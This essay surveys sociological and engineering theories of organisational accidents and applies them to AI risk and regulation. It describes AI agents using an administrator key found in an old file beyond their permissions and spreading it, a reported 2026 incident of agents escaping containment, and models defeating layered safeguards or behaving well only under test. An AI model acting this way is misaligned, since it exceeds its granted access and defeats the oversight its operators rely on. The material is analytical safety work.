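# Social and organisational causes of technology accidents, and what they mean for AI risk and its regulation

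## Accidents, causes and the social side of technology

A technology accident is an unintended event that involves a machine, plant, vehicle or piece of software and harms people, property or the environment. Safety science studies these events, drawing on engineering, psychology and sociology. Its standard cases include the explosion of the Chernobyl nuclear reactor and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, both in 1986. The physical failure is often easy to identify. In Challenger's case, a rubber seal did not hold in the cold. It is harder to explain why the launch went ahead when some engineers already knew of that weakness. Explanations of this kind involve the social and organisational causes of accidents, such as schedules, budgets, chains of command, habits of speech and pressure from competitors.

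*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) depends on social and organisational factors as much as the safety of older hazardous technologies does. It also argues that a good score on a standard test does not establish that a model is safe.

### Basic terms

In safety engineering, an accident is an unintended event that causes harm, whether or not the decisions that led to it were reasonable. An accident can also be foreseen. *Preventing slips, overruns, and cancellations*, a study of failed engineering projects, uses a definition in which accidents are undesired and unplanned "but not necessarily unexpected".

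A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Aviation's formal counterpart is the serious incident, which the Civil Aviation Authority of Sri Lanka's *Aircraft accident and incidents* defines as an incident in which an accident was highly probable. Near misses matter because they provide much the same information as accidents without the harm. In *Human error*, the psychologist James Reason (2000) argued that an organisation that does not collect and analyse near misses cannot tell how close it has come to disaster.

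A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm if conditions turn unfavourable. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for analysing hazards, illustrates the difference between hazard and harm with a nuclear plant. Whether a release of radioactive material kills anyone depends on the wind and the distance to the nearest town. The plant's engineers can control the release but not those conditions, so the release is the hazard and the deaths are the loss. Leveson and Thomas add that a hazard must be a state worth preventing altogether. Flight is therefore not a hazard, even though an aircraft in flight could crash, because preventing flight would remove the reason to build aircraft.

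AI policy uses some of these words differently. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out the definitions of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states. An "AI incident" is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. The term includes deliberate misuse and breaches of copyright. An "AI hazard" is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an AI incident, including a near miss. A count of AI incidents by the OECD's definition is therefore not a count of accidents in the engineer's sense.

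A contributing factor is a condition that made an accident more likely or more severe but was not enough to cause it alone. The test of likelihood or severity comes from Annex 13, the accident investigation rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. Under Annex 13, naming a cause or contributing factor does not assign fault or legal liability. But *Removal of “Causes” in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023), a position paper by the international airline pilots' federation IFALPA, contends that journalists often read only the paragraph headed "causes" and turn it into a list of culprits. The federation wants to replace "causes" with "contributing factors", and investigators in Australia, Brazil, New Zealand and several other countries have already stopped using the word "causes".

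A socio-technical system consists of a technology, the people and organisations that build and use it, and the rules and setting they work within. *The Missing Variable* (2025) counts any AI system that supports a human operator's decisions as one. Kroll and colleagues define the system very broadly, including procurement, the choice of performance measures, review procedures and staff incentives. They do so because harm can arise from how the parts interact, even when every part works as its designers intended.

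### The last event and the older conditions

In most accidents, a human act comes just before the harm, and that act gets attention first. James Reason called such acts active failures, meaning the slips, mistakes and rule violations of people in direct contact with the system. He distinguished them from latent conditions, such as understaffing, an alarm that nobody trusts or a procedure that nobody can follow. These result from earlier decisions by designers, builders, managers and procedure writers. A latent condition may do no damage for years, until it combines with an active failure and a local trigger. The decision that created it may not have been a mistake at the time.

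The distinction matters in practice because managers can find and remove a latent condition before anyone comes to harm, whereas the next slip is hard to foresee. Reason also thought that blaming the person at the end of the chain appealed to people for reasons unrelated to safety. It is emotionally satisfying, it suits managers who want to keep the institution out of the matter, and it was legally convenient, at least in Britain. He cited aviation maintenance as evidence against such blame, because assessors there judged about 90 per cent of quality lapses to be blameless.

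Accounts of an accident can disagree even about the last act before it. Reason wrote that the Chernobyl operators violated plant procedures and switched off one safety system after another. Kroll and colleagues, who rely on later histories, write that the operators insisted they had followed procedure and that the investigation found no deviation from it. The two accounts agree better on the conditions that were already in place. Reason wrote that the Soviet Union had no culture of reporting mishaps. Kroll and colleagues describe a government in a hurry to build reactors. They also write that the safety test was delayed many hours into the night because nearby factories needed power to meet their end-of-quarter quotas, so it fell to a late shift who did not recognise the danger.

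### Five groups of factors

The older conditions fall roughly into five groups.

- Organisational factors are the arrangements by which an institution gets its work done, such as staffing, incentives and reporting lines.
- Communicative factors concern how information about risk travels and in what form: warnings, handovers between shifts, the wording of a manual or an alarm.
- Cultural factors are the norms that people in a workplace, a profession or a country take for granted, for instance whether a junior may contradict a senior.
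- Contextual factors are the circumstances around a technology and its makers, including the setting of use, competition and outside oversight.
- Aesthetic factors are matters of styling, look and manner, so far as they change what people expect of a product or how they use it.

The groups overlap. A permanent rush to release products is a habit of mind, but a bonus scheme and a rival firm may be driving it, so an analyst could put it under any of three headings. The groups are most useful as a checklist to avoid overlooking a type of cause. Aesthetic factors are the easiest to overlook. Kroll and colleagues draw six recurrent failings from past disasters, including incentives, haste and the suppression of bad news, but none concerns appearance. Engineers tend to encounter aesthetics as part of interface design, where *The Missing Variable* focuses on displays that overload the operator.

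### An example: the emergency department

Triage is the first sorting of emergency patients by urgency. According to the systematic review *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, under-triage (ranking a patient's urgency too low) can delay treatment for someone gravely ill, while over-triage ties up scarce staff and worsens crowding for everyone else.

Suppose a small hospital buys an AI tool that ranks arriving patients from 1 (most urgent) to 5. One night a woman comes in with nausea, exhaustion and an aching jaw. She is having a heart attack without the usual chest pain, and the tool ranks her 4. The nurse on duty feels vaguely uneasy but accepts the rank. The woman waits three hours and suffers lasting damage to her heart. The nurse's acceptance is the last event, and the hazard is a seriously ill patient waiting with nobody watching her. If a passing doctor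 had noticed her colour in time, it would have been a near miss.

One organisational factor was the hospital's decision to pay for the tool by taking the second triage nurse off the night shift. *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications* reports that a triage nurse ordinarily has three to five minutes to weigh complaint, vital signs and history. The nurse on this shift had less. With a colleague beside her, she would probably have had time to look again.

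Earlier that day the tool had ranked two similar patients too low. The day nurses corrected both rankings but did not mention this at the handover, and that omission is a communicative factor. A specific warning would have given the night nurse, who was already uneasy, a reason to doubt the tool.

Nurses in the department see overruling the tool as a slight to the senior doctors who chose it, so they will do it for a definite reason but not on a hunch. This custom is a cultural factor, and without it the hunch might have been enough for them to overrule the tool.

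The supplier had tested the tool in a large city hospital, in the daytime, on patients whose test results were often already on file. No regulator required a trial in the place where the tool would run. This contextual mismatch is the most realistic part of the story. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, a review of such tools, criticises the lack of validation across several hospitals.

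Finally, the screen shows the rank as one large green numeral, in the style the hospital uses for laboratory results, with no sign of how uncertain it is. A display that made the rank look less certain might have prompted a second look. This aesthetic factor is the most speculative of the five, because only an experiment could show how much a green numeral influences a tired nurse.

The software need not have malfunctioned. Kroll and colleagues describe a real tool that allocated extra care to high-risk patients in the United States, using the past cost of each patient's care to estimate how ill they were. Less money is spent on Black patients than on others with equivalent conditions, so the tool underestimated their needs, even though its developers had been explicitly concerned about bias. The recorded harm from AI triage has so far been milder than in the invented case. *Patient safety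 and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, reports under-triage rates between 2 and 17.2 per cent, and no study in it attributed a serious adverse event to a tool.

### Why several factors can pass the test at once

Each of the five factors plausibly passes the test from Annex 13. They can all pass because responsibility for an accident is not a fixed quantity to divide up, an idea epidemiologists gave up long ago. *The causal pie model* illustrates this with an electric lamp, which needs a bulb, a wire, a closed switch, a grid and a source of power. If any one is removed, the lamp goes dark, so each accounts for 100 per cent of the light, and the five together for 500 per cent. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* quotes a stricter formulation by the philosopher J. L. Mackie, in which a cause is an insufficient but necessary part of a condition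 that is itself unnecessary but sufficient for the result. In the hospital, the cut in staff would have harmed nobody by itself. It caused harm as part of a particular combination of factors, and other combinations could have led to the same harm.

Most contributing factors change the probability of harm rather than switching it on or off, but the arithmetic is similar. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of the five factors doubles the chance of a serious misranking that nobody catches, and that with all five present 32 patients in 100,000 come to harm. Removing any single factor halves the number to 16. By this measure each factor accounts for 50 per cent of the harm, and the five shares add up to 250 per cent. Removing all five leaves 1 patient in 100,000, a reduction of about 97 per cent. The number of cases prevented by removing a factor depends on when it is removed. The first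 removal prevents 16 cases and the next four prevent 8, 4, 2 and 1, whichever factor comes first. Under these assumptions, no factor can be singled out as the most important. The same thing happens with real data. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* notes that the shares of a disease attributable to separate exposures may sum to more than 100 per cent.

The test also misses some causes when investigators consider only one change at a time. Suppose no warning could have overcome the custom against overruling the tool, and the nurse would never have thought of overruling it without a warning. Neither a better handover nor a freer culture would then have helped on its own, so each factor fails the test, even though fixing both would have saved the patient.

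### The dispute over the word "accident"

Writers on AI policy have often divided the risks into accidents and misuse. Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, define accidents as the unpredictable failures of powerful but fragile machine learning systems, which focuses on the software. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, give the usual definitions: accident risk is harm from AI systems that behave in unintended ways, and misuse risk is harm from people who use AI unethically, above all with malicious intent. They object that both categories cover only the last step before the harm, and they add a structural perspective, which concerns how technology shapes the incentives and surroundings of decision-makers and how those in turn shape technology. They illustrate it with the European railways of 1914, which ran as intended and were not misused. On one prominent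 reading of the origins of the First World War, which historians still debate, interlocking railway timetables forced governments into rapid, all-or-nothing mobilisation.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example from AI is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Commentators at first blamed its vision system. In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account, the car detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had turned off the emergency brake. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, at a time when they felt they had to impress a new chief executive. To recognise structural risk, Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest imagining one person behaving better and seeing whether the danger would remain much the same. In the hospital it largely would, because another nurse on the same shift, with the same screen, would probably have accepted the 4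 as well.

The machine learning researcher David Krueger (2023) went further in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong about risks to human survival, most of which he considers structural. He argued that calling the outcome an accident absolves developers who should have known better, some of whom almost certainly did. "A known side-effect is not an accident," he wrote in the discussion. He thought "misuse" was no better a name, because hardly anyone wants a catastrophe; people accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves.

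Several readers disagreed about the word "accident". Rohin Shah replied to Krueger that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or firm did wrong. Steven Byrnes noted that the official commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant, assigned plenty of blame. Olivier Coutu, however, noted that road safety specialists are abandoning "accident" because it sounds like an excuse. Krueger granted that Shah had a point and clarified that he objected to the two-way split more than to the word.

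This dispute is partly about connotation, and the engineering definition settles that part by leaving open whether the decisions behind an accident were good ones. A substantive disagreement remains. On the account above, Uber disabled the brake deliberately but did not intend the death. Lawyers recognise two kinds of fault short of intending harm, recklessness (knowingly running an unjustified risk) and negligence (failing to notice a risk that a careful person would have seen). An accident can involve either, so calling an event an accident doesn't settle whether someone traded safety for speed.

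### Kinds of evidence

Knowledge about these factors comes from several kinds of work, each with its own weakness. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* observes that the assumptions in an accident model shape the analysis and therefore its result. Investigations of single accidents go deepest, but the investigators know the outcome, which can make a decision that was reasonable at the time look like an obvious error. Experiments can isolate one factor, but usually with volunteers who have little at stake and in tasks much simpler than the real ones. Surveys record what people are willing to say about their workplace, which may differ from what happens there. Comparisons of accident rates before and after a new rule seldom separate the rule's effect from the effects of other changes in the same years. Incident counts depend on who notices and reports. For example,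 the OECD's monitor gathers its cases from public sources, as OECD's *Name it to tame it* explains, so it omits harms that never become public.

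## Theories of organisational accidents and their extension to AI

Sociologists and engineers have proposed several explanations for how disasters happen in competent organisations. Some attribute them to warnings that nobody acts on, others to the structure of the technology or to constant pressure to save money. These causes require different remedies, so it matters which of them apply to AI.

### Turner: the incubation of disasters

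*The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), by the British sociologist Barry Turner, draws on official inquiries into British accidents and disasters over an 11-year period and describes disasters as developing in stages. An organisation starts with accepted beliefs about its hazards. Events that do not fit those beliefs then accumulate unnoticed, in what Turner called the incubation stage. Eventually a precipitating event brings on the disaster and discredits the old beliefs. A public inquiry follows, and its recommendations turn a vague problem into a well-defined one that the industry can write rules about. *Organizational Disasters* (Choo, 2008) focuses on how people handle information during incubation. They filter out warning signs or fail to recognise them, so nobody acts and the problems grow.

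If Turner was right, investigators should find warning signs from long before the accident. They usually do, but this is weak evidence for his theory, because organisations that never have a disaster also accumulate odd events and unanswered memos, and nobody holds an inquiry into them. A proper test would count the neglected signs in organisations that had disasters and in those that did not.

### Perrow: complexity and coupling

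The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island and published it in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He thought that interactive complexity and tight coupling together make some accidents unavoidable. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines interactive complexity as the potential for parts to interact in unplanned ways that operators cannot see or cannot immediately understand. Tight coupling means that parts depend on each other so closely that a change in one rapidly affects the rest.

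Complexity lets small failures combine in unforeseen ways, and tight coupling spreads the effects before anyone understands what is happening. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open, the instruments gave partly contradictory readings, and the operators acted on a mistaken understanding of the reactor's state. Either property alone is less dangerous. A university is complex, but it is loosely coupled because a colleague can take over a sick professor's class. A railway is tightly coupled, but its parts mostly interact in a simple, expected order.

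Perrow also argued that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled needs decentralised and centralised control at once, and he doubted that any organisation could provide both. Complexity requires decentralised control because only the people close to an unexpected interaction can work out what it is, and they need freedom to experiment. Tight coupling requires centralised control because there is no time to experiment and an uncoordinated action in one place affects the whole system.

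Perrow argued that backups, the obvious remedy, add complexity of their own and encourage people to take more risk. In support, Dulac, Marais and Leveson cite the 1966 accident at the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off, blocked the coolant and caused part of the core to melt. Perrow preferred to divide a system into modules, so that a failure in one does not spread. *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity* (Perrow, 1999) describes these as units connected by monitored links, and accepts that they are less efficient. Where such a division is impossible and an accident could be catastrophic, as with existing nuclear plants, Perrow thought society should give up the technology.

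The main objection to the theory is that Perrow may have classified systems with their accident records already in mind. He placed whole industries on a chart with complexity on one axis and coupling on the other. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues compare the chart with the industries' records in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009). Nuclear weapons and aircraft are in the dangerous corner, where complexity and coupling are both high, yet no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in over 60 years and airliners rarely crash. Manufacturing is in the safe corner, although oil refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. Perrow conceded, in a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote, that he might have inferred an industry's coupling from a rough idea of how often it had accidents. He wrote that a real test would need more rigorous concepts and systems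 outside his original set.

A defender can answer that overall accident rates are the wrong measure, because the theory concerns only accidents in which several failures interact unexpectedly. Frequent roof falls in a mine are therefore not evidence against it. Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, narrows normal accidents further, to those in which everyone tries very hard to play safe and the system fails anyway. He therefore excludes Chernobyl, Fukushima and Bhopal, which he attributes to bad management, with complexity and coupling only contributing. This protects the theory from many counterexamples, but investigators nearly always find that somebody cut corners, so few accidents are left to test it on. In 1984 Perrow expected a major nuclear disaster within ten years. Chernobyl happened two years later, but under his later definition it does not confirm the theory.

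Leveson and colleagues suggest classifying individual designs instead of industries, using features that an engineer can observe before any accident. That would make Perrow's theory testable. It would also weaken his case for pessimism, because engineers can often choose a more loosely coupled design.

### High-reliability organisations

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Karl Weick and their colleagues started from the opposite observation, that some organisations run hazardous technology for years with very few serious accidents. They studied American air traffic control, electricity grids, firefighting teams and two aircraft carriers. They found habits including constant attention to small failures, reluctance to accept simple explanations, and readiness to let whoever knows most about a problem decide what to do. These organisations also duplicate important tasks. On a carrier, for example,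 at least three people control the setting of the gear that stops a landing aircraft.

Weick answered Perrow's dilemma by arguing that an organisation can be centralised and decentralised at the same time. Shared training and assumptions replace central command, so people can decide locally and still coordinate. If this is right, two organisations running the same technology should have different accident rates, depending on their habits.

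Leveson and colleagues reject much of this research, mainly because they think it confuses reliability with safety. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, while a system is safe if it causes no unacceptable loss. NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed although every component met its specification. Its legs produced a spurious signal as they unfolded, which was normal and expected. The software engineers had been led to believe that such a signal meant the craft had landed, so the software shut down the engines.

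They also object to the choice of cases. The researchers picked organisations with good records, so they could not tell whether organisations with bad records had the same habits. The cases were also unusual. Air traffic control divides the sky into separate sectors and keeps aircraft far apart, which makes it loosely coupled. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can postpone flights in bad weather. In both, the technology was well understood and slow to change, and safety was almost the whole purpose of the work, whereas most companies exist to sell something else.

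The criticism also applies to local authority. The lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier may call off a landing, but this authority only allows a move to a state that is almost always safe. At a busy airport, a pilot who breaks off a landing may come close to an aircraft taking off on a crossing runway. No individual pilot has the information to prevent this, so the people who design the runways and procedures have to.

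La Porte's side has a partial reply. He and Paula Consolini attributed the stable technology to a "drive for technical predictability", which suggests that the organisations worked for their stability and did not simply inherit it. An AI company could in principle do the same by releasing new models more slowly, but it would have to do so while facing competitors, and the organisations in the original studies had no significant ones. SUBSAFE, the US Navy's programme for keeping submarine hulls watertight, is the only case in which Leveson and colleagues were confident that safety had complete priority. In 45 years the Navy had lost no submarine in the programme through a failed hull. But the programme covers one narrow hazard, and the Navy, unlike an AI company, cannot go bankrupt.

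### Vaughan: how a warning sign becomes normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan identified two mechanisms in her study of the decision to launch Challenger. The first is the normalisation of deviance. An organisation notices a departure from its safety norms and proceeds anyway, and nothing bad happens. It then treats that departure as acceptable, so the next, slightly larger one seems like a small step. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applies Vaughan's work to AI companies and emphasises that this process needs no bad intent and that the people involved sincerely believe they are acting safely.

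People take too much comfort from past success. If each launch of a product carries a 5 per cent chance of disaster, the chance of 20 launches without one is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent. A very dangerous product could therefore easily have a perfect record after 20 launches.

Vaughan's other mechanism is structural secrecy. Large organisations divide their work and pass information upwards through several layers, each of which summarises it. An engineer's serious doubt can reach the top as a routine item even though nobody meant to hide it.

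Vaughan's account competes with a more familiar one, in which managers knowingly weigh the profit from breaking a rule against the cost. The difference matters for policy because larger fines might deter managers who calculate this way, but will have little effect on people who don't think they are breaking a rule. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail that found normalisation in every sector. They accept that such cases show how normalisation works but not how often it ends in an accident. Vaughan's theory would gain more support if investigators found written approvals that each cite the one before.

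### Rasmussen: drift under pressure

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, described a similar movement but explained it by everyday pressure. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997), he pictures work as movement inside a space with three boundaries. The firm goes bankrupt beyond the first, the workload becomes unbearable beyond the second, and the work becomes unsafe beyond the third. Managers push away from bankruptcy and staff push away from overwork. People constantly try small variations in how they do things, and these two pressures cause the variations to add up to a drift towards the third boundary.

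Layers of protection do not stop the drift, because nobody notices when one of them lapses. Suppose a plant makes ten dangerous errors a year, and three departments each run an independent check that misses one error in ten. About one error in a thousand gets through all three checks, causing one accident a century. If one department drops its check to save time, the rate rises to one accident a decade, but several years will probably pass without one, so the change will seem harmless. If all three departments drop their checks, each relying on the other two, the plant has ten accidents a year.

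Rasmussen found this pattern in the capsizing of a ferry off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. Separate groups had made decisions about the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo, passenger numbers and the timetable. Each group was trying to save money in its own area and could not see how its choices combined with the other groups' choices. Rasmussen thought that in cases like this, preventing the final error would probably only postpone the accident.

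*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* turned Rasmussen's account into a computer model and reproduced the drift he described. The result shows that his assumptions are consistent, but because the model is built on them, it cannot show that real firms behave this way. Evidence for that would have to come from firms' records showing safety margins that shrink gradually in several departments at once.

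Rasmussen thought that wider safety margins do not necessarily help, because people adapt and use up the extra room. He preferred to make the boundary of safe operation visible and let people practise working near it. Campaigns for a better safety culture can counter the drift towards this boundary, but only while they continue.

### Silbey: can a company install a safety culture?

Managers often treat safety culture as something they can put in place once. In *Taming Prometheus*, the sociologist Silbey (2009) reports that references to the term more than quadrupled between 2000 and 2007, and she distinguishes three meanings. Some writers mean the attitudes of individual workers, and others mean an organisation that managers can engineer. Silbey defends a third meaning, in which culture emerges from what people do together, including their conflicts, and nobody can reliably steer it. Kroll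 and colleagues repeat her warning that engineers treat culture like an operating system they can install.

Her objection is partly political. Programmes to improve safety culture tend to focus on the attitudes of the people with the least authority, who then end up being held responsible for accidents. She expects more from competing centres of power inside an organisation than from a single set of shared values. Here she disagrees with Weick, who thought shared assumptions could coordinate people.

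Leveson and colleagues reply that managers can still shape the conditions in which people act, and that doing so is an effective way to change a culture. Some evidence supports them. Kroll and colleagues cite research in which team training substantially improved safety when it helped people overcome barriers such as rank. Silbey's warning still applies to a company that runs the training and changes nothing else. A junior employee may learn to object, but the objection will make no difference unless the company has already decided to accept a delay.

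### Leveson: safety as control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), treats safety as a problem of control. In her model, STAMP, a system is safe as long as its parts stay within constraints, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. An accident happens when nobody enforces a constraint effectively.

Enforcement works through a loop. A controller, which may be a person or a program, acts on a process, receives feedback on the result, and interprets it with a process model, a picture of how the process works and what state it is in. Many accidents begin when that picture is wrong. The Mars Polar Lander's software, for example, wrongly registered that the craft was on the ground. The same loop exists at higher levels, where managers control engineers through budgets and policies and receive reports in return, and regulators control companies.

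Leveson and colleagues used the approach to simulate NASA's programme for returning astronauts to the Moon. Attempts to speed up development shortened the simulated schedule by less than 2 per cent, because rushed work had to be redone. They also made the design much less safe. Early attention to safety improved both the schedule and the budget. These results depend on the model's assumptions, but they contradict the common belief that making a system safer always takes longer.

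STAMP has a weakness similar to that of Perrow's theory. Analysts can redescribe almost any accident as a failure of control, so no accident could count against the theory. It is better to judge STAMP as a method, by whether it helps analysts find hazards that other methods miss.

### Three AI systems on Perrow's chart

The table places three invented AI systems on Perrow's two axes. The system in the last row is an AI agent, a model that itself uses software to carry out a task over many steps.

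| System | Interactions | Coupling | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrasebook translator for tourists | Simple | Loose | The traveller sees a puzzled face and tries again |
| Hospital adviser that suggests treatments | Complex | Moderate | It depends on records, test results and staff habits, but a doctor can stop to check |
| Fleet of AI agents on shared servers | Complex | Tight | The agents use each other's output within seconds and share the same access keys |

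A system's position depends on how people use it. *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) mentions a man who got into trouble with the authorities after software mistranslated his "good morning" as "attack them". Translation software is much more tightly coupled when its output goes into a police investigation than when a tourist uses it. Similarly, the hospital adviser would become more tightly coupled if it sent prescriptions straight to the pharmacy.

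The agent fleet faces Perrow's dilemma. Someone who knows a task can best judge whether an agent's odd behaviour is harmless, which favours local control. But a bad instruction can spread through the fleet in seconds, which favours a central switch that stops everything. The designers could avoid part of the dilemma by giving each group of agents its own servers and keys, but this would be slower and more expensive, as Perrow said of modules in general.

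### The control loop of an agent fleet

Suppose a company runs 200 agents that maintain its customers' websites. The safety constraint is that no agent may change a system outside its own task.

| Part of the loop | In the agent fleet | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | The engineer on duty | She lacks the authority to stop the fleet, or two engineers each assume the other is watching |
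| Action | Pausing an agent or withdrawing its key | It comes too late or reaches only one agent |
| Process | The agents and their shared servers | Agents affect each other in ways nobody planned |
| Feedback | Logs, alerts and the agents' own reports | It leaves out what matters |
| Process model | Her picture of what the agents are doing | It no longer matches reality |

One night an agent cannot finish a job because it lacks permission. It finds an administrator's key in an old file, uses it and leaves a note in the shared workspace. Other agents read the note and do the same. Each correctly reports that its task is complete. The engineer's screen shows completed tasks and errors. Errors are falling because the agents are no longer denied access, so she concludes that the fleet is working better than usual.

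When an alert finally identifies the first agent, she pauses it and thinks she has solved the problem, but dozens of other agents still have the key. Her action is consistent with her understanding of the fleet, but that understanding is wrong. The control loop above her can fail in the same way, as when her managers see fewer errors and decide to double the number of agents.

Leveson and Thomas's handbook lists four ways in which a control action can be unsafe, and all four could happen here. The engineer may never withdraw the key. She may pause an agent halfway through a database change and cause the damage herself. She may withdraw the key after an agent has already copied the data. Or she may lift the pause before anyone has found the cause. The analysis suggests specific repairs, such as an alert whenever an agent uses a key that nobody issued to it, and a single command that withdraws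 a key from the whole fleet.

### Extensions to AI

Matthijs Maas applied Perrow's theory to AI in a 2018 paper on regulating for "normal AI accidents". Bianchi and colleagues built on that work by adding two properties to Perrow's two. The first is availability. Anyone can download a capable model, whereas few people can build a reactor, so things can go wrong in far more places. The second is incompleteness, meaning that an AI system works only up to a certain level of accuracy and often fails in unfamiliar conditions.

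They judged that AI was already complex but not yet tightly coupled, because few systems connected one model to another, and they expected that to change. They also wrote that AI systems could not yet take on tasks they were not designed for. That claim is out of date. Barkett and colleagues cite OpenAI's report on a July 2026 incident in which agents under evaluation escaped containment and broke into another company's systems.

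As evidence of complexity, they point out that the language model GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. This part of their argument is open to the criticism that Leveson and colleagues made of Perrow. Perrow's complexity concerns how the parts of a whole system interact, so the number of parameters is a poor measure of it. A model can be impossible to interpret and still be part of a simple system if a person reads every output before it has any effect.

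Gazos and colleagues (2025) also applied this body of theory to microgrids, which are small local electricity networks, and Roel Dobbe (2022) applied Leveson's approach to AI. Kroll and colleagues cite Dobbe's 2025 work to support the criticism that many technical safety methods only improve how a model functions and leave responsibility for safety with front-line developers or customers.

The six recurrent failings that Kroll and colleagues draw from past disasters, their "unlearned lessons", each have a counterpart in AI.

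- Organisations perceive risk poorly. Operators and regulators of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s, discounted early incidents because they trusted its design. AI developers trust benchmark scores in the same way.
- Incentives reward the wrong things, as at Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes. In AI, staff targets favour releases and growth, and safety reviewers cannot veto a launch.
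- Hurry becomes permanent. The US Navy lost the submarine Scorpion after it had cut safety work from an overhaul to return the vessel to service sooner. AI companies release test versions that customers then rely on as infrastructure.
- Bad news does not travel. When a stress test at Silicon Valley Bank showed that rising interest rates threatened its bonds, the risk department changed the assumptions in its model. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later. In AI, companies sideline research on harms or send it through their lawyers.
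- Safe components do not make a safe system. AI developers tend to add a filter or a second model that checks the first, without examining how the whole system behaves.
- Organisations push responsibility down to operators and users. Early factory owners blamed workers for injuries from machines that had no guards. An AI company can do the same by putting a "human in the loop", who then takes the blame for an error that he or she had little chance of catching.

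The older cases are well documented, but all of them ended badly. Leveson and colleagues criticised the high-reliability researchers for studying only successes, and a list drawn only from disasters is similarly one-sided. Many companies are always in a hurry and never have a catastrophe. The list is useful for deciding where to look, but not for estimating how likely an accident is.

Barkett and colleagues claim more narrowly that AI companies show four mechanisms that preceded earlier disasters. Commercial and national competition creates production pressure, so people who want to delay a release have to prove their case. Each model released without a catastrophe gives false assurance about the next. Structural secrecy separates safety teams from the executives who decide on releases. Independent oversight is weak because the companies write, carry out and enforce many of their own safety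 tests.

They openly acknowledge the limits of this argument. Normalisation of deviance becomes fully visible only after a disaster, so they offer no proof that it is happening now. Safety researchers have resigned and companies have rewritten their safety policies, but that would also happen in organisations that were learning. An engineer can inspect a worn seal, but it is often unclear whether a model's odd behaviour is a warning sign. People in the AI field also discuss its dangers far more than NASA or Boeing discussed theirs.

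They propose a way to separate the two explanations. If companies are learning, their safety policies should change after new information about risk emerges. If they are normalising deviance, the policies should change after competitors' moves, and the wording should become more permissive. Anyone can check this against published versions of the policies. This test is the most useful idea in the paper because it could disprove the paper's argument before an accident happens.

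### Is AI a special case?

All these extensions assume that AI is similar enough to older technologies for the theories to apply. Kroll and colleagues explicitly defend this assumption. They criticise Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Dan Hendrycks and others for treating AI as so new that safety has to be reinvented, and they reject questions about risk "from AI" that ignore the particular system in which people use it.

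The best argument against extending these theories to AI is that a capable model may work against its safeguards, which a valve or a wing cannot do. A valve sticks for reasons unrelated to the alarm meant to detect the fault, whereas a model pursuing a goal may treat the alarm as an obstacle and look for a way round it. This argument does not require AI to be new in every respect.

This reduces the protection that layered safeguards provide. Suppose a system has three safeguards, and each misses one dangerous action in a hundred. If the failures are independent, only one dangerous action in a million gets past all three. Now suppose that a model can try again after each failure and can tell which safeguard stopped it. It needs about a hundred attempts to find a way past the first safeguard, and about a hundred more for each of the others. That is about 300 attempts in total instead of a million,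 and software can make 300 attempts very quickly.

Testing also becomes less informative, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only while the test lasts, whereas a valve behaves the same way on a test bench as in a plant. The same problem affects the feedback in STAMP. Engineers are used to incomplete feedback, but they do not normally have to worry that the process will shape it to mislead them. An organisation that learns from near misses will also learn little if the system conceals them. These concerns are hard to dismiss as speculation after the July 2026 incident, in which, by OpenAI's account, the agents escaped by combining several security flaws.

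Kroll and colleagues answer part of this by arguing that complicated software has always surprised its makers, and that unexpected behaviour is not evidence of "inherently new capabilities". Another reply is that older systems also contain intelligent parts that get round safeguards, namely people. Workers prop open fire doors, and Rasmussen built his theory on how they adapt to every new protection. Banks and armies have long guarded against insiders who cheat. A third reply is that a model can do only what its access allows, and people in an organisation decide how much access to give it and how closely to watch it.

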